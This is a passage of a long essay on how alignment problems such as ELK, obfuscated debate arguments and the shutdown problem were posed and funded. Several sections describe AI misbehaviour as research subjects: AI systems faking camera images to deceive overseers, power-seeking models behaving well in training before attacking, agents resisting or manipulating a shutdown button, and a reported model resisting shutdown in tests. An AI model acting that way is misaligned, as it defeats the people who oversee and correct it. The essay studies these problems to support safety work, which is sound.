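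The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that this is possible in general. For each type of network, there should be an estimator that works for every network of that type when given a suitable explanation of the network, roughly no longer than its list of parameters. In the time it takes to run the network on 1/*ε*² random inputs, the estimator should achieve an average squared error of at most *ε*² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error you would expect from averaging the outputs on those inputs.

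The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that its estimates may not rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose it is given only an argument that a network's average output is 0. It is then run on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing explains why the other inputs should also produce 1. ARC accepts this seemingly perverse answer to avoid trusting a model just because it behaved well in tests. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so this principle isn't fully precise either.

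An early version of the principle let the explanation simply state the answer. Neyman closed this loophole by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. In another version, a program builds the explanation while the network is training, in about the time training takes. This keeps ELK's requirement that a safe system shouldn't need many more resources than an unsafe one.

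Neyman writes that ARC previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". With the principle, researchers can pick a type of network and try to beat sampling on it.

#### Networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for wide networks with random weights, the same general type that ARC uses in its White-Box Estimation Challenge. The program tracks cumulants, which include the averages and covariances of the neurons' values. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. The program calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, without running any inputs through the network.

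For a network with *n* neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach an average squared error of about *ε*². The new method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*², which makes it about *n* times faster. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when the target error is small enough.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments with 256 neurons per layer and a more common activation function, the best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the number of neurons per layer, and *K* is the highest order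 of cumulant the program tracks. The conjecture implies that wider networks are easier to estimate and deeper ones are harder.

The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. An event that rare would usually not appear in 5,695 samples.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the lower efficiency may be because their guarantees cover only random networks, and a network stops being random as it learns.

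### What ARC still lacks

Michael Winer, who also works at ARC, describes the whole plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Developers would watch a model during training, record the structure it acquires, and use that structure to improve an estimator. They would use the estimator to estimate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, then train the model to make that probability very small. So far, ARC has estimators for a few simple kinds of system.

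ARC understands much less about how to record structure. Winer admits that ARC can't yet point to one non-trivial example it understands completely, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He thinks developers will probably have to watch the training, because most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs, and even less on how to define a good outcome mathematically.

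Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan meant for ELK, has made the least progress. According to Winer, nobody has turned it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture". He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner".

After leaving ARC in January 2025, David Matolcsi listed many of the obstacles in posts that ARC shared on its site. One is deciding what needs an explanation. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appear together in its training data, and there is no deeper reason inside the network. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also be accepted as just a fact about the data, the explanation can't reveal deception. If everything needs a deeper explanation, a program might use up its computing time deriving the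 theory of gravity from a model that has learned only that apples fall and the moon orbits the earth.

Another obstacle is that an unusual reason can be harmless. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the vault's AI builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond is still there, but for a reason that never came up in training, so the detector may raise a false alarm. The detector might also miss a real attack, because an AI that seeks power may have behaved well in training as the best way to gain power, and may later attack people for the same reason.

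ARC's best idea for telling these cases apart was that tampering leaves contradictions when the AI does only half of it. If the AI fakes the picture on one of two cameras, the pictures disagree. If it carries out only half of an honest plan, it may lose the diamond, but both cameras will show that the diamond is gone. Matolcsi liked this idea but described a case where it fails, for which ARC had no solution. If the thief is also tampering with the cameras, an honest AI that defends only half of them also leaves pictures that disagree.

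In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC dropped some of the assumptions that had worried him. It now wants to explain everything a network does that follows from computation alone, taking only facts about the input data as given, so it no longer has to decide which parts of the network deserve an explanation. ARC concedes that this makes the plan look much more ambitious and moves more of the difficulty to its early steps.

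### Whether ARC is still working on ELK

A physicist who visited ARC for two weeks in late 2025 wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that ARC had "shifted their agenda" since ELK. Neyman's account of the matching sampling principle shows what has changed. He starts with a simple plan: developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs and train the model until the detector almost never goes off. The plan could fail because a model smarter than the detector could fool it, or because catastrophes could be too rare for developers to estimate their probability.

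ELK is about the detector that gets fooled, while the matching sampling principle is about the estimate. Neyman mostly sets aside the problem of the fooled detector. His example with the three conditions assumes that testers can tell whether each condition holds. This is like assuming that the vault's owners can tell whether the diamond is there.

Winer suggests a way the two could be combined. Each fact the model learned in training would also become part of the explanation. If the model planned to exploit a chemical reaction that no human knew about, the estimator would have the same information and the estimated risk would go up. The owners would then benefit from the model's knowledge without a reporter to put it into words. This would achieve much of what ELK was for, but it relies on the parts of the plan that ARC understands least.

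For now, ELK is more a motive for ARC's research than its subject. The new estimators are an advance on a problem that has little to do with AI deception, and they work on networks that have learned nothing and so have no latent knowledge to elicit.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments in December 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. These arguments are a serious obstacle to debate between AI systems because the honest debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to point to the step that fails.

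Factoring large numbers illustrates this. When a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes, a computer can quickly establish that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater says that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but has to guess which one to challenge and will usually guess wrong.

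The judge sees a long argument and an opponent who can't find anything wrong with it. A true argument would often look the same, so the judge can't reject every long argument that an opponent objects to. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the factor is either, so it doesn't need to be smarter than the honest one.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules for AI debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then has to show that some of these probabilities are too high or too low. The process repeats on a smaller claim until the debate reaches something a person can check.

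In the factoring example, the estimator can now give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9% without finding the mistake. This is right on average, since 999 of them are true, and a prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't do any better.

For the new rules to work, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also require the argument to be *stable*, meaning that its conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. The argument that the number is prime doesn't meet this requirement. If the number really were prime, every claim would have a probability of 100% and the conclusion would be certain. If each claim instead had a probability of 99.9%, and the claims were independent, the probability that all 1,000 were true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

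An honest prover can sometimes find a better argument. Prime numbers, for example, have short certificates of primality that a computer can check. But some true claims may have no stable argument, and the result doesn't cover those.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, for a significant class of arguments, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as a dishonest one. For those arguments, their result answers the objection that Barnes and Christiano raised. The proof assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly and that the debaters play the game well. It doesn't show that training will produce debaters who do.

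### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem began with *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. They imagine an agent that maximises one utility function, *U*ₙ, until someone presses a button, and then switches to another, *U*ₛ, which rewards it for shutting down. The agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button if it expects more utility from *U*ₙ, and a reason to get them to press it if it expects more from *U*ₛ.

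An obvious fix is to compensate the agent for the difference. Whenever someone presses the button, the agent receives an extra amount of utility equal to

E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press].

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, but the compensation gives it a new reason to interfere. Suppose a project is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with equal chances. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 5. If the agent instead arranges for someone to press the button exactly when the project fails, then no press means the project succeeded, so E[*U*ₙ | no press] is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 in either case, although the project is no more likely to succeed.

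Soares and colleagues called this managing the news. They found a version that avoids it, but that agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It also has no reason to ensure that any agents it builds obey the button. No proposal they examined met all their requirements.

#### Giving up complete preferences

Elliott Thornley's theorems, which won a prize in 2023, helped show where a solution might be. They assume, among other things, that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If it values them equally, a small improvement to one makes the agent prefer that one.

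Thornley proposes dropping this assumption. His agent has no preference between a short run that ends in early shutdown and a long run, even if one of them is made slightly better. It does have preferences between runs of the same length. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an agent collects coins and can spend one to interfere with the button.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if shut down early | Coins if not | Expected coins |
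|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Interfere with the button | 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An agent that maximises its expected number of coins will interfere with the button. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. In both cases it would get one fewer coin by interfering, so it doesn't interfere.

This also avoids the contradiction that Maximilian Snyder found between two reasonable requirements. Thornley's agent won't choose an action that is worse both when someone shuts it down and when nobody does. But when two actions make shutdown equally likely, it doesn't always prefer the one with the higher expected utility.

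Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues tested a way to train such agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. The agents received less reward for a run if they had often chosen runs of that length before. The best strategy was therefore to vary the length of the runs and collect as many coins as possible in each, which the agents learned to do.

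These experiments show that a reward can produce the intended pattern of choices in very simple agents. Further assumptions are needed to conclude that a capable agent trained this way would refuse to give anything up to avoid shutdown. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences may have reasons to complete them, a conclusion Thornley disputes. The proposal would also do little to help with a model that resists shutdown because it is confused about its instructions, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Google DeepMind's tests.

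### Why the results differ

The obfuscated arguments problem has the most direct solution, though only a partial one. Barnes and Christiano described a particular game, a dishonest strategy that wins it, and what an honest player can't do in response. Other researchers could change the rules and prove that the strategy no longer worked under stated conditions.

Work on the shutdown problem led less directly to a partial solution. Soares and colleagues stated their requirements in terms of utilities and probabilities, so other people could prove that some natural requirements conflict. The proofs showed what a designer might give up. Thornley proposed a solution to a changed version of the problem, because Soares and colleagues were looking for a suitable utility function in 2015 and his agent can't have an ordinary one.

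ELK led to different problems because its statement helps researchers reject methods much more than it helps them build one. To build a good reporter, ARC needed to know what the relevant knowledge looks like inside any network, which the ELK report did not define. ARC instead tried to define what counts as an explanation, then looked for a way to measure whether an explanation was good enough. Each new question was easier to work on than the one before, but solving it contributed less to solving ELK.

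This doesn't mean ELK was a worse choice of problem. It is harder to state precisely partly because it concerns what to do when people can't check what happened. The debate result, by contrast, assumes people can check the smallest claims, and Thornley's experiments assume the designers can measure how long a run lasts and how many coins the agent collects.

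## How unsolved problems have shaped decisions about money and effort

An unsolved problem can change what people work on even if nobody makes progress on it. Christiano went back to running ARC in 2026 to pursue a precise research goal. MIRI, which had posed open problems for years, stopped treating technical research as its main job. A British government institute published a long list of research problems and offered to pay people to work on them. All three have explained their reasons, so we can ask how much the problems influenced each choice.

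### Christiano's return to ARC

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano justifies his decision with rough numbers. He starts from the 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC reaches them, he expects the risk of an AI takeover to fall "by a lot". Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce that risk by about 2% in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

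He doesn't explain how a 10% chance of success becomes a 2% cut, but we can work backwards. Leaving out the smaller benefits, the cut is

(chance of success) × (share of the risk that success removes) × (share of that chance that depends on ARC's present work).

The chance of success is 0.1, so the other two factors have to multiply to 0.2. These are some of the combinations that fit:

| Share of the risk that success removes | Share of the 10% chance that depends on ARC's present work | Chance of success without that work |
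|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 8% |
| 80% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 6% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% |

Christiano writes that doing the work now "significantly increases" the chance of success, so he may have something like the third row in mind. If so, he thinks that in most cases where ARC succeeds, somebody would have succeeded anyway.

The 20–30% figure affects how much success could help. Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and that AI takes over in half of those cases and in 10% of the others, where developers use good methods badly. These invented numbers give a total risk of 20%, of which 12.5 points come from methods breaking down. If ARC's success prevented all of those takeovers and none of the others, it would remove 62.5% of the risk. About a third of the chance of success would then have to depend on the present work.

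The 10% estimate depends partly on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he considers less likely than not. If we treat the first as certain and give the second a 40% chance, the rest of the plan, which includes handling models trained on real-world data and finishing in time, must have about a 25% chance to give 10% overall.

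This argument depends mostly on ARC's newer problem, predicting what a network does from its weights, and little on ELK. The newer problem's precision reduces the money and effort at risk. Christiano calls it "a specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. A 10% chance of success is much more attractive if you can stop after a year when the approach isn't working.

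Much of his reasoning doesn't depend on how well the problem is stated. He thinks other people undervalue this kind of work and that ARC would benefit from starting early. He also argues that if every safety project of ARC's size were equally promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall a great deal. Fifty independent projects that each cut the risk by 2% would bring it from 20% to about 7%. He has also divided his own effort. When he announced his return, he was still advising the US government one day a week, and he has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI.

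#### Objections from readers

One commenter didn't see how existing methods could "scale" when current models are already misaligned. Christiano replied that he would say the methods had broken down once nobody could get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The commenter still thought his estimate far too low. Most alignment work consists of adjusting models' training tasks. As far as the commenter could tell, recent security incidents had happened at similar rates in all models, however much their developers had invested in alignment. Christiano thought such adjustments more likely to work than the commenter did. If the commenter is right, a backup plan is worth more than Christiano thinks, so the objection disputes his estimate but doesn't count against his decision.

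In another exchange, less favorable to him, a reader asked how takeover could be fairly likely even where existing methods work, if the overall risk was only 20–30%. He replied that people might also avoid takeover where existing methods fail, by finding new methods or agreeing not to build uncontrollable AI. But he added that enough can go wrong even where existing methods work that a technical person should by default try to reduce the risk in those cases. By his own account, then, ARC is an exception to this default and needs a special argument.

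Another commenter doubted that a network's weights contain what ARC needs. They argued that to judge whether an employee did what a manager intended, you have to know what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken, and how the result affected other people. An explanation of the employee's reasoning can't supply all of that. Someone else asked how ARC would ensure that its methods preserved a question's intended meaning. Christiano said that ARC is working on computations, where the meaning is exact, and will then move on to events that people can observe, and finally to hidden facts, such as whether the diamond is really there. He has some ideas about hidden facts, but they are "far from a complete story".

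This postpones the original difficulty of ELK. Solving that difficulty is also not among the three goals Christiano lists for his 10% figure, so anyone who doubts that ARC can handle hidden facts should lower their estimate of how much success would help. Christiano answers that a partial solution would help a lot. Developers could estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over. This works unless the model can take over in a way that an investigation would miss.

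One reader objected that the plan was a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano agreed that the plan might well fail but said it wasn't really related to P = NP. Another reader pointed out that anyone who can explain compactly how an AI does something can probably build a more efficient AI. This seems a serious drawback, and Christiano's post doesn't estimate how large it is.

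### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI also judged both the progress of research and the time available. MIRI (2024) says that for most of its history it had worked on how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. It had concluded that this research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". This could mean that the problems were harder than expected or that AI was progressing faster than expected, and the order of events helps to distinguish these explanations.

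Almost two years before ChatGPT, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the organisation's main project had "largely failed". The project had sought new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort, and MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around then.

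MIRI had no alternative to technical research until 2023. That October, it announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority". Soares said in the announcement that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths, but that growing public awareness of AI had opened up new political possibilities. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) gives the same two reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development. Persuading them to do so is now the main objective of MIRI's communications strategy.

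MIRI seems to have stopped because its research failed, and it chose what to do next because of politics. Slow research would have been acceptable with a century to spare, but it became a reason to give up because AI was progressing quickly. MIRI doesn't say how much weight each of these factors had.

The problems MIRI had posed, such as tiling agents and ontology identification, apparently mattered less than the attempt to build something new. That attempt was mostly private, and Soares wasn't sure why it had failed. People who abandon a loosely defined project may not learn whether the goal was impossible or they simply went about it badly. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team that worked on the foundations of agency a "slam dunk", because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agents. The same employee thought the later research push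 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". This is one insider's opinion, but it implies that the published problems were worth more than the private attempt at a solution.

The open problems also did not lead to agreement on what to prioritize. Yudkowsky, Soares and the new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, disagreed about which technical research was promising, so in 2023 the board gave each of them a separate research budget.

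MIRI changed what it spent money on more than how much it spent. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. It warned that donors who had funded alignment research might not want to fund policy work, though it thought the case for policy work might be easier to make to donors because it was simpler and less technical.

Unsolved problems are still part of MIRI's case that nobody should build superintelligent AI. MIRI argues that people are nowhere near ready for it, and one reason to believe this is that nobody knows how to align it. It matters less here that so few people had worked on MIRI's problems, because a government deciding whether to allow a project now mainly needs to know whether anyone has a solution or is likely to have one soon. If nobody has solved a problem, the government has a reason to wait even if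 the problem is easy.

### Paying people to work on a list of problems

In a talk in October 2025, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described well-posed problems as central to attracting people to alignment research. "Scientists and researchers are motivated by well-posed problems", he argued, so alignment researchers should write their problems down in the language of each discipline and explain what each formal version leaves out. Edmund Lau and others wrote up the talk as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*.

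He thought a few new ideas might be enough. People had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches, so there was a good chance somebody from another field would see something new. He cited public-key cryptography, which depends on the idea that some operations are easy to do but hard to reverse. Even if every project failed, evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would help governments decide what to allow.

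UK AISI had already started writing problems down. In July 2025 it launched a fund called the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers eleven areas, including cryptography, economics and cognitive science, which the institute chose because it thought AI safety researchers underrated them.

#### What is on the list

Some of the problems are very precise. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that the proof behind prover-estimator debate uses an exponential-time algorithm. AISI suspects this is unavoidable, and asks researchers to prove that it is or find a counterexample. It also asks for a proof of an ARC conjecture that formalises the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. AISI also wants ways to estimate rare probabilities, even if they are far too slow to use.

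Others are much looser. One entry on the same page is a request for alternative ways of building advanced AI that would reduce the risk from misalignment, which could mean almost anything. UK AISI's *Interpretability* poses a question that falls in between: do lie detectors that read a model's activations find what the model believes, or what it thinks the user believes? This is close to ELK's distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator.

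Earlier unsolved problems clearly influenced UK AISI's list of research areas. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, Irving and two colleagues partly solved the problem in 2025, and AISI then listed ten follow-up questions about debate. But such a list can also steer people towards its writers' interests. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute warns that a more detailed topic isn't necessarily more important, and that much of the difference in detail comes from what its staff and collaborators had worked on so far, but a newcomer may still prefer the topic with ten ready-made questions.

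The UK AISI alignment team argues in its agenda that researchers who can't tell which problems are critical drift towards those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. It proposes sketching a full argument that some AI system is safe, then splitting it into the claims that would have to be true. People can work on many of these claims at once and more easily notice when nobody is working on one. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that precise problems misdirect research, but it depends on having a good overall argument to split up.

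#### Who got the money

The fund started with just over £15 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year, according to a calculation in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund had reached £27 million by the time the UK government published *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* on 20 February 2026.

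According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the funding. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals, and funded 60 projects, about one application in thirteen. The projects received an average of roughly £450,000 each.

People from other fields did respond. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI, and what an AI should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a way to train networks that makes it easier to predict which of many possible solutions the training will reach. Some of the money also pays for posing problems. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* reports that Ben Van Roy will try to formulate a general mathematical model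 of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

The list's contribution to this is harder to judge. Applicants could propose work that wasn't on it, and the offer of up to £1 million, computing resources and help from AISI's researchers would attract applications even without a list. Some areas came with far more detailed questions than others, so AISI could check whether the areas with more detailed questions attracted more good applications from newcomers. That would be weak evidence, since the areas differ in other ways, but better than the total number of applicants.

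A clear problem can also lose out when funders compare projects. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on research priorities multiplied experts' ratings of each area's importance and tractability to give a score of up to 25. Experts considered eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. A hypothetical area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability would score 10, while one rated 4 for both would score 16. ELK's clear statement and long list of failed strategies may have helped convince experts both that it matters and that a two-year grant won't solve it.

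UK AISI had planned to take new applications for *The Alignment Project* in summer 2026. It now says on the project's page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Giving well-posed problems to AI

By late 2026, AI could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If AI can also solve open problems in alignment, people may contribute most by stating those problems well.

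Some would go further and leave stating the problems to AI as well. If later systems can do a year of today's research in a day, a year of work now saves only a day. Whoever does the research later will also know more about the AI that needs aligning. On this view, people should spend their time making the next systems safe enough to help, and slowing the development of dangerous ones.

Christiano disagrees because he expects AI to speed up some kinds of work much more than others. In *Returning to ARC*, he worries that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that AI will therefore help least with ambitious projects people haven't already systematised. Even very capable systems may struggle to split a long project into parts they can work on in parallel. In an unfamiliar area, people may not understand an AI's solution quickly enough to rely on it.

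An invented example shows why this favours posing problems early. Suppose a project takes people five years to formulate and another five to solve, and AI can solve it 100 times faster but can't help formulate it. Starting from nothing, the project would take 5.05 years. If people had already formulated the problem, AI could solve it in about 18 days. If they had also spent five years solving it, that extra work would save only those 18 days.

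The argument depends on AI staying much worse at formulating problems than at solving them. There isn't much evidence either way. In its list of problems on benchmarks, UK AISI asks for a test of how well models judge research advice, and for evidence that scores don't simply rise with general progress in AI. It knew of no earlier work on this. Until someone builds such a test, rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence of whether AI is becoming good at judging which theorems to prove.

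Posing problems is also hard to separate from solving them. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a cycle in which progress on concrete problems clarified the big picture, which in turn led to more technical progress. ARC found its present goal only after years of work on earlier ones. People who leave all the solving to AI might therefore get worse at posing problems.

AI could already work on some of AISI's questions about debate. For example, it could try to prove that the exponential-time algorithm is unavoidable, and a computer could check the proof. But AISI also asks whether its definition of a stable argument is the right one, which a proof checker can't determine. If the definition is wrong, even many correct theorems about it might not make debate any safer.

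Language models have already produced some results where the target is a number, such as the programs they wrote for ARC's 2026 contest. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible.

A commenter on Christiano's post described another attempt, which used one of ARC's AlgZoo networks, with 432 parameters. According to a summary that the commenter had Claude write, their method calculates the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, the same figure that sampling gives. To meet ARC's standard for an explanation, the method also has to use less computation than sampling needs for an equally accurate estimate. The commenter offered to share the code with ARC, which could measure the computation to determine whether the method meets that requirement.

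Winer thinks ARC can already divide much of its work on estimators among academics from different fields, each of whom knows a particular kind of computation well. The same tasks should suit AI. ARC's questions about real-world data still require too much background to hand over, although he expects to be able to separate out some self-contained pieces. He thinks the most neglected part of ARC's plan is the question of what goal to give an AI. Working on it requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent grasp of alignment as a whole, and he knows few people who have both.

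## Whether the value can be judged in retrospect

Anyone deciding which problems to pose or fund would like to know which earlier ones were worth the effort. Alignment research has a short record to learn from, but mathematicians have been setting each other problems for centuries.

In his 1900 lecture *Mathematical Problems*, David Hilbert said that a good problem should be clear enough to explain to the first person you meet in the street, difficult enough to be tempting, and not so hard that it would "mock at our efforts". ELK meets these standards quite well. Most people can follow the story about the diamond, and contest entrants who had never worked with ARC reached many of ARC's ideas within weeks. De Blanc's corridor is just as easy to explain.

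Even when a problem met such standards, Hilbert thought its worth depended on what science gained from it, which he considered difficult and often impossible to judge in advance. Some of his examples had led to discoveries without being solved. Nobody in 1900 could prove Fermat's claim that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. But Hilbert credited the problem with leading Ernst Kummer to invent ideal numbers, which became central to number theory. After inventors failed to build a perpetual motion machine, physicists asked what must be true of nature if such a machine is impossible, and arrived at the conservation of energy.

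Hilbert also recalled that Johann Bernoulli had offered his problem of the curve of quickest descent as a "touchstone", so that mathematicians could test their methods on it. Christiano and colleagues wanted people to use ELK in much the same way.

### What P versus NP produced while still open

Suppose you want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. If you had the list, a computer could quickly check all 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find the list that is much faster than trying every group of 300, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most experts believe the two are different, but nobody has proved it. Researchers have proved results, called barriers, which show that several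 kinds of argument can't settle the question.

#### Three barriers

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the first one in the 1970s. They imagined giving every computer an oracle, a box that instantly answers one kind of question. Many proofs about computation still work when every computer has the same oracle, because they only involve running programs and never look inside them. One example is a proof by diagonalization, which constructs a problem that every fast program gets wrong on at least one input.

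In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch uses the example of relativization to show how a barrier can be a theorem and not just a researcher's remark that their methods can't go any further. Baker, Gill and Solovay built one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A proof that worked with every oracle therefore couldn't settle the question either way, because its conclusion would be false for one of these two.

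Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the second barrier, natural proofs, in the 1990s. To show that some function needs a large circuit, mathematicians often look for an easily tested property that most random functions have and no function with a small circuit has. But cryptographers believe that there are pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but which no efficient program can tell apart from random ones. A test for the property would tell them apart, so a proof of this kind that one problem is hard would also give a fast method for another problem assumed to be hard. Aaronson, in *A Woitian links, links, links post (slightly stale but still edible)*, says such a proof would "bite its own tail". The barrier applies only if pseudorandom functions exist.

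By the 2000s, some proofs about circuits had got past both barriers, partly by replacing logical formulas with polynomials, which a computer can evaluate at many more points than 0 and 1. In *Algebrization* (2008), Aaronson and Wigderson strengthened the oracle to match this method by letting some of the computers query a polynomial version of it. They found that the newer method couldn't settle P versus NP either. People are still finding barriers of this third kind. Chen, Hu and Ren presented several in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025).

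#### Whether the barriers helped

Knowing which methods will fail narrows the search for a proof. According to Aaronson, the natural proofs barrier meant that researchers needed an argument that exploits something special about the function in question, and diagonalization was one of the few such arguments they had. The other two barriers meant that diagonalization needed a new ingredient. Ryan Williams's proof that certain very hard problems have no small circuits of a restricted type combined diagonalization with a new ingredient, which is partly why it excited people.

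A bigger test came in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* has determinant *ad* − *bc* and permanent *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large matrix quickly, but nobody had found a fast way to calculate the permanent. The proofs show that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs end with diagonalization, which should be how they avoid the natural proofs barrier.

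Neither proof used geometric complexity theory, a research programme that had worked towards this result. Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he can't say what this means for the programme's future. On this one problem, what researchers knew about which approaches fail has held up better than the programme, their most ambitious plan for finding a proof.

The barriers still don't show how far away a solution is. Fortnow and Aaronson have both known them for years, but Fortnow expects no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine", while Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels that one is not far off. Aaronson had also thought it might be nearly as hard to prove that multiplying large matrices must take substantially longer than reading them, until OpenAI proved it that same week. If experts can misjudge the difficulty of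 exactly stated problems by this much, we should be wary of anyone's sense of how hard ELK is.

### Why alignment has no barriers like these

A barrier first requires an exact description of the tools people may use, but that isn't enough. The ancient Greeks knew precisely what a ruler and compass can do, yet for a very long time people were sure that these tools couldn't trisect every angle and had no idea what a proof of that would look like. Gasarch takes this point from a book by David Richeson in his post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), and admits he had been in a similar position about matrix multiplication.

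Mathematicians also agree about when a proof is complete, which Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, calls unusual among disciplines. By the 1970s, they had enough proofs about computation to ask what those proofs had in common and whether it limited what such proofs could show.

ELK has something like the oracle, a world in which the human simulator fits the training data perfectly. By describing this world, the breaker defeats every method that looks only at the data. The 2026 impossibility theorem by Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalizes a version of that argument, and it is the closest thing to a barrier that work on ELK has produced. It suggests looking for methods that examine how a model works inside, as ARC already suspected.

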